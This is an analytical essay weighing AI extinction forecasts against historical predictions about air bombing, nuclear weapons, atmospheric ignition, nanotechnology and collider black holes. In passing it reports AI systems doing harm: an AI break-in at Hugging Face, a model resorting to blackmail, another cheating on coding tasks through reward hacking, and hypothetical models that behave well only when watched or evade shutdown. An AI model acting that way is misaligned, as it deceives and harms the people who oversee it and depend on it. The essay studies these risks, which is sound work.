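The a fortiori argument weakens as c rises. In the table, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly halves what the other links have to supply, and when c is 1 the comparison depends only on use and effect. The value of c has already risen somewhat for breaking into computer networks, but it has hardly started to rise for outwitting governments and armies, the capability on which most forecasts of extinction depend.

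A doubter who relies on c being low should therefore say in advance what would raise it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who are among the best-known critics of AI doom forecasts, have done something like this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, treats some of their predictions on these two subjects as already falsified and others as about to be. The latter haven't failed yet, and even a clear miss on persuasion would raise c only somewhat, but a run of such misses would gradually weaken the argument.

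MIRI's position makes waiting for proof look dangerous. It wrote in its 2024 strategy that the capabilities it worries about most "can't really be shown in a demo", because by the time anyone could show them it would be too late. If so, the a fortiori argument would look about as good the day before the catastrophe as it does today. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that a wide range separates a powerless agent from one that can take over the world, and they put Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't conquer the world. In their view, AI systems would pass through the same range, and people would see and correct problems on the way. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this picture fairly well, though OpenAI took 68 days to raise the alarm, and a more capable system might not leave so much time.

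### Speculative risks

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate unproven dangers from proven ones by calling a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero and could find out through more observation or research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, so no measurement made today would settle whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not class nuclear war as speculative, while catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

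The definition works better for individual links in a forecast than for whole technologies. Nuclear war may not be speculative, but nuclear extinction is by the same definition, since research on soot might show that the risk of extinction is practically zero. The nuclear forecast is therefore speculative at the effect link, while the AI forecast is speculative at the capability link and usually at later links too.

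*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the distinction as incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Someone who knew the future would give either catastrophe a probability of 0 or 100 percent, but everyone else has to argue about base rates and how far to depart from them. The group accepts that the AI case is harder but regards this as a difference of degree.

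That is right, but the difference in degree is large. The two Metaculus figures differ by a factor of 2.5. Among AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the same quartiles for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.25 and 12 percent, a factor of 48. A policymaker could reasonably treat an estimate that informed people agree on to within a factor of three differently from one on which they disagree that widely.

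The group's second objection is that setting speculative risks aside is a dangerous habit, even if the category makes sense. Their example is a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, which described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the curve from Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters were wrong, and the group takes this as a warning against ignoring a risk because it is unproven. But this is a single example chosen after the outcome was known, the kind of evidence that Scott Alexander warned against when doubters used it. The growthers also had measured infection rates and a history of earlier pandemics, and AI forecasters have no evidence as good.

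### No reference class and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor made their statistical case earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (which shares its name with their later paper). They see three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic: argue from past cases, deduce it from a model that both sides trust, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

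They think AI extinction fails on the first because nothing like it has happened. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps with the central questions of whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. It fails on the second because nobody has a tested theory of either. They make an exception for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The physicists use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. The tests therefore help to quantify a danger nobody has seen, although climate scientists still disagree about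 a rather similar step in the nuclear case, which is how much fires would darken the sky.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has no useful reference class, their point weakens the doubters' case as much as the forecasters'. "Failed forecasts of doom" would not be a useful reference class either, so the third premise of the argument from failed forecasts would not hold. Lewis could not point to a string of panics and conclude that this one is nonsense. The nuclear record would not be grounds for reassurance either. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), which introduces a video about the book, offers a hopeful case that people can handle AI as they have "(so far)" handled nuclear weapons on high alert. The qualification is honest, but anyone who rejects the industrial revolution as a guide to superintelligence can hardly accept the Cold War as one.

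The two critics don't quite keep to this symmetry. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked in a comment how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. A doubter can reasonably use that principle to oppose a law, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

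People who defend such forecasts answer that nobody can avoid making them. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but without a number, and listeners will assume very different ones. Stated probabilities also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10 percent. Suppose they also put the chance that some AI system will spend a month evading serious attempts to shut it down, within the next five years, at 1 percent and 50 percent. If that happens, each person's probability of extinction can rise to at most their old probability divided by the probability they gave the event. The sceptic's estimate could rise as much as a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, while the colleague's could at most double. If it doesn't happen, that counts more against the colleague's view, because the colleague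 thought the event more likely.

The defenders can also cite successful forecasts of events without an obvious precedent. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But invasions are more common than extinctions, and the forecasters learned the answer within weeks.

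This is a decent case for stating numbers, but it doesn't justify either the 10 percent or the one in a million. The sides disagree less than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. They object to using extinction forecasts to make policy.

### Can a track record show who exaggerates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of the probability of a rare event. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm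 of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

So many forecasts are needed because F and G rarely differ. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of the questions, where ε is G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, with the logarithmic score and about ε³/3, or 0.0000003, with the Brier score. Because chance affects which events happen, each score has a variance of about 0.1 per question. Detecting a difference d despite that variance takes on the order of 0.1/d² forecasts, which gives the two totals above.

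But in this example F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the luck would cancel out wherever they agreed. The number of questions needed would then fall to roughly 100,000 with either score, or to about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent. The critics' conclusion that nobody could ever detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare dangers is therefore too strong. Researchers could test for it by having forecasters answer a thousand questions about events such as dam failures and coups. They couldn't collect that many questions about extinction, so the result would still have to carry over from lesser disasters to extinction, and the critics are right that we have no evidence that it would.

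They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so someone unsure of the true figure will lean towards the high end of their range. This is less of a problem than they imply. Someone who thinks that 1 percent and one in a million are equally likely to be the true figure should report and act on the average, about 0.5 percent, which is near the top of the range. The same averaging applies to the capability link, so an even chance that dangerous AI is impossible only halves the risk.

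### Should smaller harms come first?

A theory of doom could also earn trust by first getting smaller predictions right. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that nobody can produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence and not about the systems that come before it. The critic who replied to MIRI made the same complaint about its researchers. Another participant wrote that anyone able to predict that a nuclear war would kill billions would have a pretty good explanation of how a single bomb kills millions. Likewise, people who forecast Covid infections five months ahead had a forecast for two months ahead.

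Yudkowsky answers that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Scientists can say more about the climate in 2100 than about the weather two months from now. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can be sure of losing to it.

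These examples show that the pattern exists, but they work because the evidence about the end point is excellent. Physicists have measured half-lives, and chess programs have beaten people in many games. With AI, the end point itself is in dispute. The atom example also supports the other side, because the theory behind it makes intermediate predictions. About half of a thousand such atoms should decay in the first minute, and anyone with a detector can check this.

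The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear tests mostly confirmed what physicists had predicted about blast, but they gave little support to the claim that everyone would die. A theory's smaller predictions can all come true without establishing its largest claim, so even a good record of intermediate predictions from AI forecasters wouldn't show that they were right about doom. The lack of such a record is still a fair reason for lower confidence, particularly for anyone who puts the probability of doom close to 1.

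Yudkowsky and Soares offer some smaller harms as evidence. Their online appendix lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and they say this is what one would expect if training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. If cheating had a probability of 0.9 under the theory of alien drives and 0.8 under a rival theory of ordinary, fixable faults, seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of alien drives by only 1.125. The same problem applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. It fits Yudkowsky's warnings, but it also fits the views of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who had named reward hacking as one of the more plausible risks eight months earlier.

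To separate the two theories, researchers need a case where the predictions differ. Barnett and his co-authors think developers make models safer by finding and patching faults, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If so, training that stops a model cheating in tests should also stop most of its cheating elsewhere. If models instead learn to look well behaved while keeping other goals, they should still cheat wherever they believe nobody is checking. The gap between how much they cheat in tests and elsewhere should then widen as models get better at telling when they are being watched. Developers could measure that gap in existing models.

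## Forecasts about weapons that did not yet exist

After 1945, forecasters of nuclear doom knew that the bomb worked. Other forecasters have had to predict whether a weapon would work at all, because nobody had built it or armies had barely tried it. Five well-known cases are forecasts about the bombing of cities (before the Second World War), the atomic bomb (before 1945), the burning of the atmosphere, self-replicating nanomachines, and black holes made in particle colliders.

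### The bombing of cities

On 10 November 1932 the House of Commons debated disarmament. Clement Attlee, then an opposition member, saw no defence against air attack and told the House that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out" (Hansard, 1932). (Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium calls Attlee prime minister at this point, but he did not take that office until 1945.) Stanley Baldwin closed the debate for the government. He had twice been prime minister and was then Lord President of the Council, according to Airminded, a blog on the history of air power. Baldwin hoped that younger men might give up air weapons, but he expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air.

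Baldwin argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, often full of cloud, for a few aircraft. He concluded that "the bomber will always get through". This was a fair argument in 1932, but three years later British engineers began to develop radar, which let defenders locate approaching aircraft.

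Officials had already begun to quantify the danger. In the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain, which killed 1,413 people and injured about 3,400, or 16 casualties per ton. In London the rate was 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two day raids. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, writes in *The Expected Attack* that the Air Staff used these figures in 1924 when it assumed 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them deaths.

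The expected tonnage then rose year after year. The worst raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. The planners' estimate for a single day was 100 tons in 1924, 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937, and they thought Germany might try to drop 3,500 tons on the first day. Each time, officials multiplied the new tonnage by 50. Titmuss writes in *The Expected Consequences* that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 came from. That year, planners who were considering compensation for air-raid victims assumed sixty days of attack, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. Those totals correspond to about 600 tons a day:

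600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1.8 million casualties

After reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in 1938, another department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton. The Home Office expected to need so much timber for coffins that it planned for mass burials.

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the number of civilians killed in Britain during the whole war at about 60,000, a tenth of the number forecast for two months. The toll was lower even though about 71,000 tons of bombs fell over five years, roughly twice the tonnage the forecast implied for two months. The planners made a larger error in estimating deaths per ton, assuming about 17 when the average for the whole war was less than one.

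The forecast was too high partly because the Air Staff had meant its multiplier of 50 casualties per ton for crowded places, and many of the bombs fell elsewhere. But even in large cities in 1940 and 1941, a ton of high explosive caused only 15 to 20 casualties. The multiplier came from eighteen raids in which only about 128 aircraft had reached London, and the government had not paid for research into the effects of high-explosive bombs. Titmuss also attributes the lower casualties partly to the government's protective measures and to Germany's failure to attack at the outbreak of war. People had shelters by 1940, and moving even a few miles out of central London greatly reduced the risk. The forecast therefore failed partly because the government acted on it, though Titmuss thinks officials had also overestimated what bombers could do.

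They also underestimated some effects of the raids. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, and the authorities had hardly prepared for this. Psychiatrists, however, greatly overestimated mental casualties. They expected these to outnumber physical casualties by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic and hysteria in six months.

The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in Europe during the war. That is the number the planners had expected in Britain alone within sixty days, so their fear of mass death was not foolish. Baldwin's and Attlee's much larger claim about civilization was wrong, and the planners' figures could not have supported it even if they had been right. Britain had more than 45 million people, so 600,000 deaths would have been a little over 1 percent of the population.

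### The atomic bomb before 1945

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, sent the British government a secret memorandum on a uranium bomb. Other physicists had argued that such a bomb was impossible. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs or slows most neutrons without splitting, so an explosive chain reaction cannot build up in it. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* considered what would happen if someone separated out the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235, which splits much more easily.

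A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. Neutrons are released throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface, and a small lump has so much surface for its volume that too many escape. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about 600 grams. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times as much. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their estimate of the radius was too small by a factor of only about four. The error came mostly from having to guess how readily uranium-235 splits. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the estimate "far too low" but the analysis "fundamentally sound".

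Frisch and Peierls expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. Their description fits a bomb of that size, since by the cube-root rule a one-kiloton burst knocks down most houses within about 650 metres. The Hiroshima bomb was about 16 times as powerful. Frisch and Peierls also warned that windborne radioactive material could kill people several miles away, a danger that American civil defence officials were still discounting in the early 1950s. They saw little hope of protecting a city, so they thought the best answer to an enemy's bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

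Scott Alexander uses Ernest Rutherford as an example of someone who wrongly called something impossible. In the version Alexander repeats on Astral Codex Ten, Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. In the more careful wording given in Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins*, Rutherford dismissed as "moonshine" the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. That was true when he spoke in 1933, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. His statement was a poor guide to the next twelve years, though he had not claimed to be predicting them.

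Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer in 1945, predicted that the atomic bomb would fail when it was nearly ready. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) quotes him as saying, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and had long experience with weapons. But everything he knew about explosives concerned chemical reactions, which release less than a ten-millionth as much energy per kilogram as fission does. His large reference class and reliable base rate did not apply to a bomb that worked in a different way.

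### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic bomb might make the air explode. The bomb's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. His colleague Arthur Compton called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

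Whether the air can burn depends on a contest between two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot region, and radiation carries energy out of it. The physicists compared them with a ratio:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

If the ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the burning dies out wherever it starts. Nitrogen is a bad fuel because each nucleus has seven positive charges. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures, electrons also radiate strongly as they swerve past the nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes.

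Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They made the worst-case assumption that nitrogen fuses about as readily as physics could allow, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell to only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. They had also left out another way of losing energy, which would have widened the margin.

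The report is dated after the first nuclear test, which took place in July 1945, but the work was older. A Physics Forums user, undefined314, quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that Teller had assigned Konopinski to the problem there and that his results "put the question really at rest". Even so, The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire at the test when the flash lasted much longer than he had expected. After the war, Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

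The physicists could settle this question with theory before any test because they only needed to know which of two rates was larger, without predicting either one accurately. When they were unsure of a number, they could use the worst plausible value and see whether the answer changed.

This method of using pessimistic values protects against a wrong number but not against a missing process. The Castle Bravo bomb, tested nine years after the first nuclear test, had 2.5 times its predicted yield because its designers had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. If Konopinski and his colleagues had overlooked something comparable, a factor of 1.6 might not have been enough. Hundreds of later explosions in the atmosphere, including the Tsar Bomba, give better grounds for confidence than the calculation alone.

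Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the scientists building the bomb checked it and found that it would not happen. People sometimes list this among failed prophecies, although nobody had forecast it.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines far smaller than a grain of dust that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He illustrated the danger with some arithmetic. If a replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds, then after ten hours there have been 36 doublings:

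2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion replicators

In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw materials long before that. He warned instead that tough replicators able to feed on almost anything could escape, spread on the wind like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

Drexler's best evidence that self-copying molecular machines are possible was that living cells already are such machines. He argued that engineers could make much better ones, just as jet aircraft fly faster than birds. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that a general-purpose assembler could not work, because its fingers would be too thick to place individual atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Neither had an experiment that settled the matter, and forty years after Drexler's book nobody has built such an assembler.

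In 2000, Robert Freitas, who also works on the theory of nanomachines, tried to estimate how fast the disaster could happen. Replicators give off heat as they work, so a fast outbreak would be detectable from the warming around it. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the world by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. A limit on speed would give people time to respond, but it would not limit how bad the harm could finally be.

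Drexler changed his view of the danger in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that molecular-scale manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory with machinery fixed in place would be more efficient and, like a printer, could not run wild. A replicator that could survive outdoors would be very hard to design and have little commercial use, so it was unlikely to appear by accident. They still thought that someone might build one deliberately as a weapon.

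Drexler's 1986 warning set no date for a catastrophe, and the machine he warned about does not exist, so the warning is not a failed forecast. He withdrew only his claim that ordinary industry could lead to disaster. He did so because of a better design, since there had been no accident or experiment to learn from.

### Black holes in particle colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started operating, critics feared that it might destroy the Earth. In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, very energetic collisions can create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had seen this happen. A stable one might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume the planet.

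The safety argument did not depend on those theories. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. In a collider two protons meet head on, while a cosmic ray hits a proton that is nearly at rest, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match a collider with collision energy E, a cosmic-ray proton needs about

E² / 2mc²

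where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. For the collider's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts, this comes to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and physicists have detected cosmic rays with more than 1,000 times that energy. The collider's safety assessment of 2008 estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of at least a hundred thousand complete collider programmes on Earth.

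A critic could still object that a black hole created by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, while a collider could produce one slow enough to stay. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and astronomers have observed many very old ones that survived. The collider has been producing high-energy collisions since 2010 without any sign of a black hole.

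This argument works because nature had already done the same thing many times. Nielsen explains why similar arguments often fail. Some people argue that a form of water that would freeze the oceans on contact must be impossible, because otherwise it would already have formed by chance. This argument fails because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that almost none of them have formed by chance, while someone who understood water well could search for the dangerous ones. Nielsen adds that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, not chance, so a weapon's absence from nature is weak evidence that nobody can make it.

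### The cases side by side

| Case | What people forecast or feared | Basis | Did the capability arrive? | Did the harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of cities | 600,000 British dead in sixty days; the end of European civilization | A few raids, multiplied by expected tonnage | Yes | About 60,000 British dead in the whole war; civilization survived |
| Atomic bomb | One bomb destroys the centre of a big city | Nuclear physics, with some guessed values | Yes, in about five years | Yes |
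| Burning atmosphere | A bomb makes the air explode | A known type of reaction | No | No |
| Nanomachines | Escaped replicators destroy the biosphere | Analogy with living cells; designs on paper | Not so far | No |
| Colliders | A black hole swallows the Earth | Speculative theories of gravity | The collider did; no black hole has appeared | No |

The capability arrived in two of the five cases. Even if these were a random sample of such forecasts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 85 percent. That range includes both a doubter's estimate that dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and a believer's estimate of 80 percent.

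The table contains even less evidence about the effect link. Four of the five cases involved the end of civilization or worse, but in three of those the dangerous thing never appeared, so nobody learned what it would have done. Only the bomber came into use, which leaves one test of whether people overestimate the effects of an untried weapon. In that case, they overestimated deaths in Britain by a factor of ten and the damage to civilization by even more.

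People on each side therefore tend to draw too much from their favourite case. Rutherford and Leahy show the danger of being sure that a capability won't arrive, but the success of Frisch and Peierls is not evidence about extinction, because they predicted only the ruin of a city centre. The air war is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from a few early incidents to a catastrophe. It gives no reason to doubt that a capability will arrive, since that one did, so it gives little support to the a fortiori argument, which needs forecasters to have been too ready to believe in unproven capabilities.

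### Whose forecasts get remembered

These five are also not a random sample, because they are the cases that come up in arguments about AI, and people remember forecasts that make good stories. People still quote Leahy's remark because the bomb went off a few weeks later. If he had said the same about a death ray, which inventors offered to several governments between the wars, he would have been right and nobody would quote him. Alexander gives perpetual motion as an example of something that people correctly declared impossible.

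Selective memory can greatly distort a forecasting record. Suppose people make 100 forecasts that some dangerous new capability will arrive, and 10 come true. If later writers remember 8 of the 10 successes but only 8 of the 90 failures, the success rate will look like 50%, five times the true rate. Doubters can make the opposite error by remembering the absurd alarms and forgetting the warnings that people heeded in time. For example, Time reported a lecture in which a colonel told London doctors that 500 aeroplanes could capture the city by putting everyone to sleep with gas. That story is more memorable than one about an official who ordered the right number of hospital beds.

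The remedy is to choose the source of the forecasts first and then score every forecast in it. Baldwin's 1932 speech is a small example. Writers nearly always quote the same two lines, but he made several other predictions that night. He correctly doubted that any agreement against bombing civilians would hold in wartime. He also thought that war would break down "all conventions", including the one against gas, and there he was mostly wrong, since the air forces that bombed Europe's cities did not drop gas on them. He did not expect another great war "just yet" and thought that few of his colleagues would live to see one, but it began less than seven years later. His claim about the bomber was half right, because most German bombers got through at night, but British fighters inflicted losses too heavy for the daylight raids to continue. So the speech that people cite as a classic false alarm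 also contained a correct warning and some false reassurance.

One speech can't give a base rate either. A researcher could estimate one by going through every parliamentary debate on new weapons between the wars, or every article on the dangers of technology in one magazine over fifty years, and counting how often the predicted capability arrived and how often the predicted harm occurred. Even that would leave out dangers that people didn't discuss at the time, such as nuclear winter, which almost no one discussed before the 1980s.

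### The closest case to AI

The five cases are more useful for comparing how much the forecasters knew. Frisch and Peierls had a tested theory of fission, and the energy released by a given mass of uranium limited the possible damage. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had no such limit, but they could show that the fire would go out. Those who defended the collider had no tested theory of microscopic black holes, but the survival of old stars limited the possible danger. The air planners had a poor theory, but the number of bombs Germany could deliver still limited the possible deaths.

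Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no calculated threshold, comparable to a critical mass, at which a system becomes able to outwit governments, and no upper limit on the harm short of everyone's death. Of the five cases, only the nanomachines also lack both, which makes them the closest match for forecasts that people will lose control of AI. For forecasts that people will misuse AI, the air war is probably a better comparison, because these forecasts also multiply a number of attacks by the deaths per attack and are based on very few past attacks. The planners' experience suggests that such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and that people may keep using it after forgetting where it came from.

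It is harder to believe that the feared AI capability will remain hypothetical than that the feared nanomachine will. AI systems already do some of what the forecasters feared, such as breaking into a company without instructions, whereas engineers never had even a crude assembler to improve. This difference weakens the comparison for doubters, who might like it because the nanomachine has not arrived in forty years.

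Drexler's reason for changing his mind doesn't apply well to AI either. He came to think that industry had no use for replicators that could survive outside a factory. But AI companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents that act on their own for long periods, because such agents are a large part of what their customers want.

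## The argument that proof of nuclear destruction produced restraint

The a fortiori argument counts the proof of the atomic bomb as an advantage for the forecasters. But that proof may be the reason they were wrong, and the argument then runs the other way:

1. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed leaders what a nuclear attack does.
2. Their fear produced deterrence (holding an opponent back by threatening to retaliate) and a norm against using the weapons.
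3. Deterrence and the norm prevented nuclear war, so the doom forecasts failed.
4. AI may never give a comparable demonstration that humanity survives.
5. So AI may lack the protection that made the nuclear forecasts fail, and their failure is no comfort.

Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) supports the first and fourth steps. It describes nuclear governance as a response to the annihilation of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not yet caused mass deaths".

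Some arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Let u be the chance of use when leaders have seen a demonstration, and v the chance when they have not. If the effect link is the same for both technologies and AI gives no demonstration, AI is the greater risk when c × v > u, or

c > u / v

where c is again the chance that the AI capability arrives. Suppose u is 0.5 and v is 0.9. Then u / v is about 0.56, and someone who gives the capability a 60 percent chance of arriving should rank AI above nuclear war, even though nobody has demonstrated the capability. If the demonstration made no difference, u / v is 1 and the a fortiori argument stands. So the dispute is largely about how much Hiroshima lowered the chance of nuclear war.

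### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast defeats itself when people believe it and prevent what it predicts. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the council closes it for repairs, the bridge's survival doesn't show that she was wrong.

Suppose a forecaster says that a technology has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if people do nothing, and 5 percent if they take precautions. If there is an 80 percent chance that they take them, the overall risk is

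0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The forecaster therefore puts the probability of survival at 86 percent. A sceptic who thinks the risk was 5 percent all along puts it at 95 percent. Survival favours the sceptic's view by only 1.1 to 1. If everyone had ignored the warning, the ratio would have been 1.9 to 1.

Anyone whose prophecy failed can claim that their warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence that people took a precaution because of the warning and that it could plausibly have prevented the harm. Snow's forecast does poorly on this test. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on deterrence, opened his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), with the forecast. In his version, Snow predicted nuclear war within a decade unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arms, which is a stronger claim than Snow's published text makes. In either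 version, the nuclear powers mostly didn't take the precaution, and their arsenals kept growing.

The forecasts that many countries would build the bomb fit this argument better. A secret study behind President Kennedy's 1963 warning named eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to Carl Robichaud's history in the magazine Asterisk. Only China and Israel had them by then, though India and South Africa followed. Robichaud writes that the United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and cooperated to limit it. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and after India's test in 1974 governments added export controls and stronger inspections. The superpowers also protected allies that gave up the idea of having a bomb.

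Even here, precaution explains only part of the failure. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to "a white picket fence", and he thinks most governments that could have built a bomb weighed the drawbacks and decided against it. The British politician Denis Healey had written in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. He was generalizing from three countries, and he assumed that any country able to build a bomb would want one. A forecaster who assumes that someone will misuse every dangerous AI capability could make the same mistake, although far fewer people would need to want to misuse AI for the forecast to come true.

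### How the taboo arose

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces the origins of the nuclear taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes the taboo, a belief about what one may do, from non-use itself.

Her account suggests that the first steps of the argument are too simple. In 1945 the bomb carried no particular stigma, and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in any future war. President Truman was more troubled. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, after receiving reports and photographs of the damage, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombings, and he later refused to let the military keep the bombs. Evidence of the destruction therefore restrained the one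 leader who could have ordered another attack, but it hardly changed public opinion.

Public opinion turned against the use of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and Tannenwald attributes this largely to hydrogen bomb tests and the protest movement that grew in response. The tests were scattering radioactive dust around the world, and researchers found strontium-90 in milk products. By the middle of the decade, US polls had begun to show a majority against using nuclear weapons first. Bertrand Russell, who made the boldest of the failed forecasts, was one of the movement's best-known figures, so he helped to create the norm that may have made his forecast fail.

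The Eisenhower administration fought this norm. In October 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The administration then spent several years trying to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet. By 1958 he had largely given up, and told advisers who favoured testing that the new weapons were less powerful than world opinion.

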